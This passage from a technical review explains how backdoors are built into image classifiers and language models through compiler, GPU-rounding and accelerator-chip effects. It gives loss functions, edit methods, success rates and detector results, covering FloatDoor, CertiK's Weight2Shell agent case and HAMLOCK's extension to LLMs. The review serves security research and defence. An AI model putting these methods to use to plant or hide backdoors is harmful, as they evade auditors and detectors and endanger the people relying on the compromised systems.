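"Backdoor" is a strong word for this, because nobody planted the behaviour or chose a payload. Compilation only switches the label between two classes that the original model scored almost equally. Every classifier has such near-ties along the boundaries between its classes. In the 31 models, this search found a near-tie where compilation could change the label, but that doesn't show that the other 69 are safer. Chen and colleagues still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers in three smaller networks after fine-tuning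 them, which fits this reading because further training moves the boundaries but can't remove them.

The case for the stronger word is that a natural trigger works with many different values in the other pixels. Somebody who found one could prepare many images that get one label in testing and another after compilation. But the triggers are big. In one example, the search removed 25,373 pixels, about half of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The replacement pixels were random noise, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how often the trigger would work when pasted onto an ordinary photograph. Somebody who controls half an image also has easier options. Papernot and colleagues changed only about 4% of the pixels in a handwritten digit to get a wrong label of their choice, without using a compiler.

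Möller and colleagues distinguish ordinary numerical errors, which affect inputs at random, from attacks, in which an attacker chooses the input to misclassify. By that standard, DcL-BD is a backdoor, and the 31 popular models merely have fragile predictions.

### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

Möller and colleagues create a near-tie deliberately. Their attacker knows that the victim runs the model on different GPUs, perhaps a small one for development and a more powerful one for the finished product. The attacker wants one chosen image to get the wrong label on only one of them. The first step is to train the model on a single GPU with the loss

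L = α·L_diff + β·L_class + γ·L_reg

L_diff is the highest logit minus the second-highest, so reducing it moves the boundary between the two classes towards the image. L_class is zero while the image's original class has the highest logit, and otherwise measures how far that class's logit is below the highest. L_reg is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, which discourages changes to the model's behaviour on other images. The constants α, β and γ set how much each term counts. With logits of 12 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit", L_diff is 9 and L_class is 0. Training might bring the logits to 7.000001 and 7.000000.

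Möller and colleagues then widen the difference between the two GPUs by trial and error, because rounding doesn't change smoothly with the weights and so gradients are no use. They make 256 variants of the model. In half, they permute the neurons in neighbouring layers, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but does change the order in which the GPU adds up the products. In the other half, they flip five bits in the weights. They discard any variant that keeps less than 95% of the model's original performance, and check whether any of the rest gives the image different labels on the two GPUs. If none does, they go back to the first step, for up to six rounds.

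The experiments used three image classifiers and five Nvidia platforms, with 100 randomly chosen target images for each pair of platforms. Each figure in the table is a platform's average over the pairs that include it, for models in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Platform | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100, virtual partition | 98% | 75% | 100% |
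| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Both 75% figures come from pairing an A100 with a virtual partition of an A100. The two give bit-for-bit identical results for ResNet-18, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

On ViT, the first step, moving the boundary, succeeded in 56% of attempts on its own. Adding permutations raised this to 90%, adding bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%. The attacker can also target one platform, so that the image gets the wrong label only on that platform. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts on ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, and in 64% to 93% on ViT.

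Möller and colleagues ran the first few layers on one GPU, copied the activations to another and finished the computation there to find out where the deviations arise. In one pairing, ViT's first layer caused most of the deviation. In the other two networks, small deviations built up over many layers until they happened to push the output across the decision boundary. The attack does not need a particular weak layer, since it worked just as well on ViT with pairs of GPUs that compute the first layer identically.

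However, the backdoor works only on images that the attacker has prepared, and it succeeds less often as the number of images grows, because each one needs its own distortion of the decision boundary. In one model, the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective beyond that. The attacker can choose the image and the GPU but not the false label, because the loss doesn't specify a wrong class.

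The image also has to reach the model almost exactly as the attacker prepared it. When Möller and colleagues added noise, measured in the smallest steps the number format allows, the backdoors kept working up to about 1,000 steps and then quickly failed. A thousand steps is about 0.00006 for a pixel value slightly above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the smallest possible change in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. Recompressing or photographing the target image would therefore probably disable the backdoor.

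Changing how the model is run gave less dependable protection. Processing several images in one batch left some backdoors almost fully effective and stopped others entirely, depending on the model and the GPUs. Running the 32-bit models partly in 16-bit arithmetic cut the attack's success rate to about 25% for ViT, 20% for EfficientNetV2-S and 10% for ResNet-18. Fine-tuning worked much better, with a single training step on 256 clean images reducing the rate to 6.0% for ViT, 0.3% for ResNet-18 and zero for EfficientNetV2-S. DcL-BD survives fine-tuning better, perhaps because its attacker trains most of the network to respond to the trigger, while these backdoors rely on a near-tie that disappears as soon as the decision boundary shifts.

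### Language models that respond to the machine

A backdoor that works on only four images has few uses. Later attacks on language models amplify the rounding difference into a signal that appears on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to prepare each input.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the owner has switched on a feature that makes the model run faster. They first found a layer where the feature changes the activations most consistently, and edited some of its weights so that the change flips the sign of certain values. An activation function then suppresses the negative values and lets the positive ones through, much as ReLU does in DcL-BD. They then trained the later layers to give the attacker's answer only when both conditions hold.

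They tested seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, each a choice between two answers. The mean attack success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler, 95.4% with 8-bit quantisation and 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which records a series of GPU operations and replays it. When they moved the models prepared for PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the mean fell to 55.3%.

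These averages can mislead because, with only two possible answers, an unaltered model can often give the attacker's answer. On the medical task, three of the seven unaltered models did so for at least 97% of triggered prompts. The backdoor was also not perfectly hidden, since in two of the tasks about one in ten triggered prompts produced the wrong answer even with the compiler off.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, did away with the trigger word, so that the platform alone decides how the model behaves. They left the first eight layers of the model unchanged to preserve their natural rounding differences. They then trained the next six to enlarge the difference between two platforms, A and B, at a fixed place just before the model's answer. The main part of the loss is

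max(0, m − w·(h_A − h_B))

Here h_A and h_B are the activations on the two platforms, and w is a direction learned along with the weights. The loss is zero when the difference along w is at least m. A second round of training makes the later layers produce one answer on platform A and another on platform B.

In the main demonstration, the doctored model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of test cases on an A100, the target, and in 15.7% on an H200, where an auditor might examine it. Before the second round of training, the figure was 11.8%. In a simpler test, the model began each answer with an invisible character that identified the platform. The character was correct 92% to 99% of the time, on platforms including Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs, and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba.

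In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* that such a backdoor can control a software agent as well as a model's text. With the same weights and the same greeting, a coding agent opened the calculator on a Mac but only replied politely on an A100, because the two systems treat extremely small numbers differently.

Higher precision does not reliably stop these attacks. Running the invisible-character version of FloatDoor in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the share of prompts that produced the right character on both platforms from 100% to below 1%, and deleting the smallest 10% of the weights had the same effect. But when Wang and colleagues raised the precision of their models, the mean success rate fell only to 77.1%. The higher precision did make the backdoor easier to find, because most triggered prompts now produced the attacker's answer even without the compiler.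 Fine-tuning the later layers on clean data cut success to 2% or less in every model. Loose and colleagues caution that an attacker who expected a particular defence might be able to train the backdoor to withstand it, though they did not test this.

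## Trojan circuits that swap weights inside the accelerator

The backdoors in the previous section run on unmodified hardware, but the attacker has to supply the model. If the attacker tampers with the accelerator instead, the victim can choose the model. In Clements and Lao's version of this attack, the attacker needs the network's weights before the chip ships, and few accelerator makers have them. Warnecke and colleagues designed a circuit that an attacker can build into a chip before choosing which model to target.

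### How a chip is made and where a trojan can enter

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in code, using a language such as Verilog. To save time, they buy ready-made parts of the design, called IP cores, from other firms. An IP core can be a whole neural-network accelerator. A synthesis program turns the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools arrange the gates into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A factory uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon.

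Several companies usually share this work. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that most design firms no longer own a modern factory because of the cost, so they send their layouts to a contract manufacturer. An attacker can add a trojan at any of these stages.

Dorschel and colleagues studied a small change made late in the process, in which an attacker replaces a few standard cells, the stock gates that make up a layout, with similar-looking ones that do something different. One person with access to the files could do this, and the factory would then produce the altered chip as usual. The researchers used such swaps to design a backdoor for a small processor that gives a program rights it shouldn't have. A software update cannot remove the change from a finished chip.

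A hardware trojan has its own trigger and payload. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes combinational triggers, which respond to the signals present at one moment, from sequential ones, which fire after a series of events. The prediction counter that Ahmed and colleagues added to FINN's circuits is sequential. Factory tests can miss either kind if the triggering condition is rare enough. For example, if a trigger requires one particular 32-bit value, a million random test values have only about a 0.02% chance of including it. The payload may leak information, degrade the chip's performance or stop it working, according to *TrojanLoC* (2025). In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, it changes what the chip computes.

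### Designing a trojan before the model exists

Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine run whatever models their users load, so an attacker at the design stage can't know which weights to change.

The accelerator also holds only a small part of a model at a time. Warnecke and colleagues tested their attack on the Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. The weight memory in the version they used holds about 557,000 one-byte values. They ran VGG-16, an image network with more than 14 million weights, which the software sends to the accelerator in batches.

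In principle, the attacker could store a complete backdoored model in the chip and run it in place of the owner's. In the first version of their paper, Warnecke and colleagues reject this idea because so much extra memory would be easy to spot. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, explains in BIFOLD's *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024) that they had to shrink the backdoor to fit the chip and find a way to configure it from outside.

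Their attack has four stages:

1. The attacker adds a dormant circuit to the accelerator's design. It includes a small memory for replacement weights, logic that works out where they belong, and a way to load them later.
2. Once the chip is in a product, the attacker obtains the model, adds a backdoor to a copy and lists the weights that differ.
3. The attacker loads the new values of these weights into the chip.
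4. Whenever the software sends the target model to the accelerator, the circuit replaces the listed weights as they arrive, before the chip uses them.

Different people can carry out these stages without knowing the details of the others.

This attack involves two triggers. The arrival of the target weights triggers the hardware trojan, whose payload is the swap. The swapped weights then create an ordinary backdoor in the network. A pattern on a traffic sign triggers this backdoor, and its payload is a wrong label. The chip doesn't need a circuit to recognise the pattern, because the network does that. This saves space because, as Amgain and colleagues point out, a circuit that compares pixels directly has to grow with the pattern.

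### Finding a few weights to change

The attacker wants to change as few weights as possible. Let W be the original weights and δ the list of changes, most of them zero. Let x be a picture of a stop sign, x* the same picture with the trigger, y the label "stop" and ỹ the label "right of way". The ideal solution is to

minimise ‖δ‖_0 so that F(x, W + δ) = y and F(x*, W + δ) = ỹ for every x

Here F is the network's answer, and ‖δ‖_0 is the number of weights that change.

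Warnecke and colleagues started from an earlier attack by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, which designs the trigger to excite one neuron strongly. To choose the neuron, they put the trigger on an empty image and calculated how sensitive each candidate neuron was to the trigger's pixels:

a_j = Σ_i |∂n_j / ∂t_i|

Here n_j is the output of neuron j and t_i is a pixel of the trigger. They picked the neuron with the highest total and allowed changes only in the network's final layer, which connects this neuron to the logits.

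Suppose the chosen neuron outputs 2 for an ordinary stop sign and 40 when the trigger is present. If the attacker raises the weight connecting it to "right of way" by 0.5, that logit rises by 1 for the ordinary sign and by 20 for the triggered one. If the original logits are 12 for "stop" and 3 for "right of way" with or without the trigger, the network still classifies the ordinary sign as "stop", by 12 to 4, but classifies the triggered sign as "right of way", by 23 to 12.

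A real network needs more than one change, and the attacker finds them by further training. Warnecke and colleagues assumed an attacker without the original training data, so they photographed 30 stop signs in their own city. They then minimised

Σ_x [L(F(x, W + δ), y) + L(F(x*, W + δ), ỹ)] + λ·‖δ‖_p

The first loss keeps clean stop signs correct, and the second teaches the network the false label. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets how strongly. The value of p determines which changes the penalty discourages most:

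| Penalty | How it is calculated | Changing one weight by 3 | Changing four weights by 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Number of changed weights | 1 | 4 |
| p = 1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 | 4 |
| p = 2 | Square root of the sum of their squares | 3 | 2 |

With p = 2, the penalty is lower when the changes are spread over many weights, but the attacker wants to concentrate them in a few. With p = 0, the penalty depends only on the number of weights changed, so changing a weight by 30 adds no more than changing it by 3.

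Training still leaves some weight changes that the backdoor doesn't need. The attacker therefore ranks all the changes by size and applies the largest first, checking the attack success rate on new pictures along the way. Warnecke and colleagues counted how many changes it took to reach a 90% success rate.

### How quantisation interferes

By that count, p = 0 looks like the best choice, but the accelerator uses quantised weights. Warnecke and colleagues describe a simple form of quantisation that divides the range from the smallest weight, α, to the largest, β, into equal steps. With b bits, the size of each step is

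s = (β − α) / (2^b − 1)

Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.1 to 0.1 and the chip represents each one with 8 bits. The range is divided into 255 steps of about 0.0008, and a weight of 0.05 is represented by 191, the number of whole steps between it and the bottom of the range. If the attacker raises a single weight to 0.9, the range and each step become five times as wide, and the weight of 0.05 is represented by 38 instead, although its value has hardly changed. The numbers for nearly all the other weights in the layer change too, so the trojan would have to replace almost all of them.

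The table shows how many weights had to change in VGG-16 for the backdoor to succeed 90% of the time, before quantisation.

| Share of the image the trigger covers | Earlier attack | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 617 | 813 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 80 | 202 |
| 4% | 87 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

After quantisation, the p = 0 backdoors differed from the original model in 43,739 weights, whatever the size of the trigger. The other figures stayed the same. Warnecke and colleagues therefore used p = 1, which kept the number of changes low without making any of them too large.

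Bigger triggers need fewer changes because they excite the neuron more strongly, but they are easier to see on a real sign. The number of changes also depends on the network. With a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, the p = 1 method needed 80 changes in this VGG-16 but between 499 and 654 in three networks with more neurons before the final layer. Yet a face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its final layer needed only five changes, which lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

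### Traffic signs on a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues then built the trojan into the DPU and ran it on an FPGA board. They put it in the part of the accelerator that copies weights from the computer's main memory into the chip's own memory. The circuit compares the address of each incoming batch of weights with a stored list. When an address matches, a switch replaces the values in the marked parts of the batch. The rest of the accelerator works as usual.

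Warnecke and colleagues tested the backdoor with a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels on images of 200 by 200, or 6.25% of the picture. Before quantisation, changing seven weights had been enough for a 90% success rate. The backdoor was weaker on the chip, where replacing 30 weights gave a success rate of 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at around 83% from about 40 weights.

Quantisation alone lowered clean accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the 30 replacements lowered it only slightly further, to 94.42%. An owner who noticed that the model did worse on the chip than in the original software would probably blame quantisation, which caused almost all of the drop.

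The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles to predictions. Replacing more weights requires a larger memory, and if the weights are spread over several batches, the trojan also has to check more addresses.

About one triggered stop sign in five didn't produce the false label, though Warnecke and colleagues describe the backdoor as reliable. They argue that a car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, which gives the backdoor several chances. That helps only if the failures vary between pictures of the same sign. The researchers added the trigger to the test images digitally and report no trial with a real sticker.

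The figure of 0.069% for the share of replaced weights matches 30 of the roughly 44,000 weights in the final layer. Those 30 weights are about 0.0002% or less of the whole network.

Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's configuration. An ASIC's circuits are fixed, so the attacker would need to build in a secret interface for loading the weights. The researchers argue that the attack would carry over to ASICs, including chips like Google's TPU, but they didn't build such an interface or measure how much circuitry it would add.

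### Why the file's hash still matches

The trojan swaps the weights only after they enter the accelerator. The model file is unchanged, so its hash still matches and any digital signature on it remains valid. The copy in main memory is unchanged too, so hashing the weights again just before the software sends them to the accelerator doesn't detect the swap, although it could expose the changes that Costales and colleagues make to a running program. The software gets back only the results of the calculations, so it never has the replacement weights to check.

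### Reaching the design, the model and the device

The trojan needs new memory and wiring, so it would probably be harder to add to a finished layout than the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues studied. A supplier of the accelerator design could add it more easily. An outsider might also be able to, because although Xilinx encrypts the DPU design it distributes, researchers have found weaknesses in the encryption standard. As evidence that hardware attacks are practical, Amgain and colleagues cite a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA and research that defeated a Cisco security module by modifying an FPGA's configuration, though neither case involved a neural network.

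Manufacturers often try to keep their models secret, but someone who has the device may still be able to read them. Tesla's driving computer receives encrypted weights and decrypts them only in the accelerator's protected memory. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that they could extract the key to the weights from a computer they had physical access to. The abstract of a related talk, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, describes gaining full control of an Autopilot computer and extracting code and user data. If many cars run the same model, an attacker can take it from any one of them. An insider at the company that trains or installs the model could also copy it.

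Loading the replacement weights requires access to the target. Warnecke and colleagues suggest gaining it through an over-the-air software update, a dishonest repair shop, or a nighttime break-in like those police use to plant listening devices. The attacker could put the dormant trojan in every car and activate it in only a few.

Someone with that much access might be able to change the model file directly. If the system never checks its model files, that would be much easier than tampering with a chip long beforehand. The chip attack is worth the extra trouble mainly if the owner verifies the model or might examine it after an accident.

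### When the owner updates the model

The trojan holds replacement weights for one model, which Warnecke and colleagues list as a limitation in the first version of their paper. If the model changes, the attacker may have to obtain the new version, work out new replacement weights and load them into the device, a process the researchers call "cumbersome".

Warnecke and colleagues are more optimistic about small updates in the final version of their paper. They fine-tuned three models on 4,400 new images for 20 rounds, inserted the backdoor after each round, and found that the success rate stayed high throughout. They don't report repeating this test on the chip, where the trojan also has to find the right weights and the replacements have to suit the new quantisation.

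The trojan circuit that Warnecke and colleagues built recognises its target by checking memory addresses, not the weights themselves. It would therefore still make the swap in a fine-tuned model stored in the same arrangement. They write that the trojan stays dormant for every other model, but it would presumably also make the swap in an unrelated model that used those addresses, and might damage its answers. If an update moved the weights, the circuit would miss them or replace the wrong ones. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that, after fine-tuning, the trojan could instead look for weights whose leading bits still match the original. They also note that an owner could stop the trojan from finding its targets by changing the order in which the software sends the weights.

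An update can cause smaller problems for the attacker even if the addresses stay the same. The circuit replaces weights in blocks of 16, so it also reverts the other weights in each block to their pre-update values. With 30 replaced weights, this affects at most 450 others, probably too few for the owner to notice. The update may also change the quantisation range, and the stored replacements would then represent different values than the attacker intended.

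The FINN attack avoids most of these difficulties because the compiler generates a new circuit for each network. An attacker who controls the compiler can add the trojan every time the owner rebuilds the accelerator, without reading the model or returning to the device. The trojan adds relatively more circuitry, though. Ahmed and colleagues measured increases of up to 7.49% in one type of circuit element for their small digit-recognition network, and up to 3.98% for a larger image network.

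## Backdoors divided between the model and the chip

After the chip designed by Warnecke and colleagues swaps the weights, the network both recognises the trigger and gives the wrong answer. An attacker who controls both the model and the chip can instead divide these two steps between them. The edited model recognises the trigger but still gives the right answer, and a small circuit in the chip reads a signal inside the network and changes that answer. The tampered chip behaves normally if it runs a model that doesn't produce the signal.

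Unlike an attacker who tampers only with the chip, this one leaves edits in the model file, but the circuit can be very simple.

Amgain and colleagues call their version of this attack HAMLOCK, short for "Hardware-Model Logically Combined Attack". They first circulated the paper in 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

### An earlier attack that switches off part of the network

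Li, Yu and colleagues (*Hu-Fu*, 2018) divided a backdoor between a model and a chip. They hid a small network inside a larger one. An image network stores many of its weights in 3-by-3 grids, and the small network used the five weights in each grid that form a cross. They set the other four to zero and trained the five on doctored labels. Then they froze the five and trained the other four until the whole network gave correct answers.

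The chip normally uses all nine weights. When the trojan activates, it replaces the products of four of them with zero, which leaves only the malicious network.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the hidden network had learned to swap the labels for aeroplanes and cars. With the trojan off, accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for an ordinary network. With the trojan on, the network labelled 95.2% of aeroplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as aeroplanes.

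This backdoor's trigger lies outside the input image. The simplest trigger is a wire connected to one of the chip's pins, and Amgain and colleagues argue that the need for physical access makes the attack largely infeasible against remote devices. That objection doesn't apply to every version, because *Hu-Fu* also lists triggers that depend on the chip's voltage or on a series of internal events. But to use a sticker on a road sign as the trigger, an attacker needs a circuit that responds to the image.

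### Making a neuron signal the trigger

HAMLOCK's trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel square. The on-chip detector that needs the least circuitry monitors a single neuron and fires when its value passes a threshold. Ordinary data poisoning is unlikely to produce a suitable neuron because it trains the network only on its final label, so the evidence for the trigger can be spread over many neurons that also react to ordinary features.

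Suppose a poisoned network adds the outputs of three neurons and gives the false label if the total is above 10. On a triggered image, each neuron outputs 4, for a total of 12. On a clean image, one neuron outputs 6 and the other two output 1 each, for a total of 8. The total separates the two kinds of image, but a circuit that checked only one neuron and activated at 4 or above would also activate on the clean images where that neuron outputs 6.

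Amgain and colleagues instead edit one neuron in the first layer, which computes w·x + b from the pixels x. They set its weights to zero everywhere except where the trigger will appear, so the background can't affect its output. They then either design the trigger to match the remaining weights, making it bright where a weight is positive and dark where a weight is negative, or keep the trigger fixed and change the signs of the weights to match. Finally, they choose the bias b so that only the trigger, or something very similar, makes the sum positive.

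For example, a trigger might cover four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) gives the highest possible sum, 0.7, while a grey patch with every pixel at 0.5 gives 0. Adding a bias of −0.6 changes these sums to 0.1 for the trigger and −0.6 for the grey patch. The circuit then only has to read the sign bit, which records whether a number is negative.

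A defender might inspect the first layer neuron by neuron, so Amgain and colleagues also designed a version that edits one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. Neurons in later layers don't receive the pixels directly. The attacker therefore runs about 100 ordinary images through the network, with and without the trigger, and sets each incoming weight of the chosen neuron to

w_i′ = s · |w_i| · sign(ā_i(x*) − ā_i(x))

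Here ā_i is the average activation arriving through connection i, x stands for the clean images, x* stands for the triggered ones, and s is a scaling factor. Amgain and colleagues set s to 1, so the formula changes only the signs of the weights. For example, if the trigger changes three incoming activations by +2, −2 and +0.5, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the trigger raises the neuron's sum by 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. After the formula flips the signs of the second and third weights, the trigger raises the sum by 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7.

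In this version, the circuit reads each neuron's exponent, the eight bits that record the scale of its value, and fires only if all three exponents exceed their thresholds. Checking several neurons helps because even a deliberately edited neuron's values on triggered images can overlap with its values on clean ones. In a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with one edited neuron and 97.7% with nine, though clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%.

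A second circuit delivers the payload by raising the logit of the attacker's class. The amount is 1.1 times the largest logit the attacker saw on a sample of clean images. If the largest logit was 20, the circuit adds 22. A stop sign with logits of 12 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit" then ends up with 12 and 25.

Adding a few more gates allows more complicated trigger conditions. In one test, the circuit required two patterns together, and the attack succeeded 0% of the time with either pattern alone and 100% with both. A counter could also keep the backdoor dormant until a car had driven a certain distance, so that the failure would look like wear.

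### Success rates and the size of the circuit

Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on four sets of images, using LeNet for the digits and VGG-16 for the rest. The table shows the versions that edit weights to suit a fixed trigger. Each accuracy figure compares the original network with the edited one.

| Images | Clean accuracy, one neuron | Attack success, one neuron | Clean accuracy, three neurons | Attack success, three neurons |
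|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9% → 98.5% | 100% | 99.1% → 99.1% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 94.7% → 93.7% | 100% | 98.0% → 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.9% → 91.2% | 100% | 92.9% → 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 71.6% → 69.0% | 100% | 71.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% |

Without the tampered chip, the edited networks gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images.

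Amgain and colleagues estimated the size of the circuits by running their design through commercial chip-design software for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. The one-neuron trojan took up about 71 square micrometres and the three-neuron trojan about 100. In an accelerator for ResNet-18, either one adds less than 0.004% to the area and about 0.01% or less to the power use. Their accelerator for VGG-16 is much smaller because it reuses the same circuits for many calculations, and the three-neuron trojan adds 0.10% to its area and 3.39% to its power use.

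The abstract gives the overhead as "as low as 0.01%", the favourable end of this range. It also calls the trojan undetectable, on the grounds that normal variation between manufactured chips would hide such small differences. That argument is weaker for a 3.39% rise in power. The figures are also estimates from design software, not measurements of a finished chip.

### What the backdoor detectors missed

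Amgain and colleagues tested the edited models with several backdoor detectors, and did the same for DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that sits entirely in the weights. Neither NeuralCleanse, which searches for patches, nor MNTD, which looks for statistical signs of tampering, ever flagged HAMLOCK. Both also missed DFBA every time, so these two tests don't show that dividing the backdoor made it harder to find.

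The results for IBD-PSC and TED, which use the network's internal workings to detect triggered images, are more informative. They caught between 81% and 100% of DFBA's triggered images but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. Amgain and colleagues ran the HAMLOCK tests without the tampered chip, so the edited model labelled the triggered images correctly and there was no misbehaviour to detect.

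Once the model is on the chip, the false labels do appear, but the owner may be able to see only inputs and outputs. STRIP and BBCaL, two detectors designed for this situation, performed at or near chance against HAMLOCK and little better against DFBA. Of the detectors tested, only IBD-PSC and TED catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, although Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports this of the tools as a group.

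Further training and pruning (removing neurons that seem to do little) didn't remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still succeeded 100% of the time, and the three-neuron version at least 89.5%. Even training on examples of the attack didn't help, because the model already labelled those images correctly, so there was no error to correct. The abstract says HAMLOCK evades defences without being adapted to them, but Amgain and colleagues made one exception by adjusting the one-neuron version before the pruning test so that pruning would not simply remove the neuron.

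A backdoor can be hidden from someone who inspects the weights even if it isn't divided between the model and the chip. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a backdoor for image classifiers that is entirely in the weights. The attacker adds the backdoor and random noise to a trained model's weights. According to the paper's proof, no efficient test of the weights can distinguish the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise. But this backdoor produces the false label on every machine, so anyone who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor on any of them. HAMLOCK's model produces the false label only on the tampered chip, so testing the trigger on other hardware would not reveal its backdoor.

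### Detecting a trigger in a language model

Swarup Bhunia, who worked on HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security in June 2026 that he expected the method of watching activations to work on language models with different payloads. In November 2026, Amgain and colleagues extended the method to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* They had to change the detector as well as the payload.

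A trigger word can appear anywhere in a text, and the words around it affect the activations it produces. The circuit also checks every token, so a single false alarm can spoil a whole answer. Amgain and colleagues first tried to detect the trigger using one neuron with a threshold. When they edited the model lightly, the circuit detected 78.9% of triggered prompts. Stronger edits raised this to 98.3% but also made the backdoor easier to discover. WeightWatch, a detector that looks for activations shifting in the direction of a weight change, flagged 87.5% of triggered prompts, up from 4.5% with the lighter edits.

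Their solution was to compare activations with each other. Let h be the list of activations for the current token at one layer. The circuit checks several conditions of the form

h_a > h_b

and fires only if all of them hold. Suppose it checks two, h_1 > h_2 and h_4 > h_3:

| Token | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 | h_1 > h_2 | h_4 > h_3 | Circuit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
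| Ordinary word A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary word B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Every value in the first row also appears in the same column for an ordinary word, so only the combination of activations distinguishes the trigger. The result stays the same if the context doubles all four values or adds the same amount to each.

If eight unrelated comparisons each held for half of all ordinary tokens, all eight would hold for one token in 256, and a prompt of 50 tokens would set off the circuit about 18% of the time. Amgain and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that already tend to hold for the trigger. They add up to eight, one at a time, each time picking the one that rules out the most remaining ordinary tokens. A small edit to one layer's weights then widens the gaps between the compared values.

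In the three main models, the finished detectors used six to eight comparisons on average. They fired on 98% to 100% of triggered prompts and 0.7% to 1.7% of clean ones. Without the weight edit, the detector for Qwen2.5-3B fired on every clean prompt, while the one for Llama-2-7B still fired on 97.4% of triggered prompts and 3.5% of clean ones.

### A key that wakes a stored response

HAMLOCK's payload raises one logit by a fixed amount. This works for a classifier, which gives a single answer. A language model generates a new token at every step, and the right token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the circuit kept raising the logit for "No", the model would write "No No No No". A fixed bias can't make the model answer "I don't like football" to a question about football and "I don't like jazz" to a question about jazz.

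Amgain and colleagues considered having the chip push the model's activations in a direction associated with the behaviour they wanted. The model would then write its own sentences, but the chip would have to store a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, adding 2,048 stored numbers made the model refuse up to 82% of triggered prompts, while adding 100 made it refuse at most 27%.

They therefore stored the behaviour in the model and used the chip only to wake it. The storage is in a feed-forward layer, a part of a language model that processes each token separately. The layer first turns the token's activations into a longer list of values, m, and then multiplies this list by a table of weights:

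v = W · m

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats this table as a memory, in which a pattern in m is a key and the output v is its value. A small change to W can add a new key-value pair. The paper makes such changes to edit facts in a model, and the attacker uses the same method to store a response under a key that ordinary text should never produce.

To make the key, the attacker picks a few positions in m that ordinary text leaves mostly inactive, and gives each a value well above the largest seen in clean examples. Suppose ordinary text never raises m_3 above 0.5, and the attacker edits W so that the layer adds 2 · m_3 to a signal for refusing. Ordinary text then adds at most 1 to that signal, but if the chip sets m_3 to 5.5, the layer adds 11 and the model refuses.

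The real key covers several positions. Amgain and colleagues also trained the edited layer so that the model answers normally when it receives decoys, which are random values in the same positions. Their chip stored 20 numbers for Llama-2-7B, ten for each of two layers, and the model refused every triggered prompt in this comparison.

The circuit inserts the key at only one token and doesn't interfere while the model generates the rest of the answer. It leaves the other values in m unchanged, so they still carry information about the prompt.

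### Triggers that the model writes itself

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so the model can set off the backdoor itself. In an example from Amgain and colleagues, a user asks for a recommendation for an AI assistant. The prompt contains no trigger, so a filter that checks only prompts would find nothing. But the model mentions OpenAI in its answer, which sets off the backdoor and changes the rest of the answer.

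Accelerators process the prompt and generate the answer in separate phases, and the chip already tracks which phase it is in. The attacker can add a condition to the detector so that it fires only during generation. A backdoor in the weights alone can't reliably distinguish the two phases, because the same tokens in the same positions can produce the same activations whether the user or the model wrote them.

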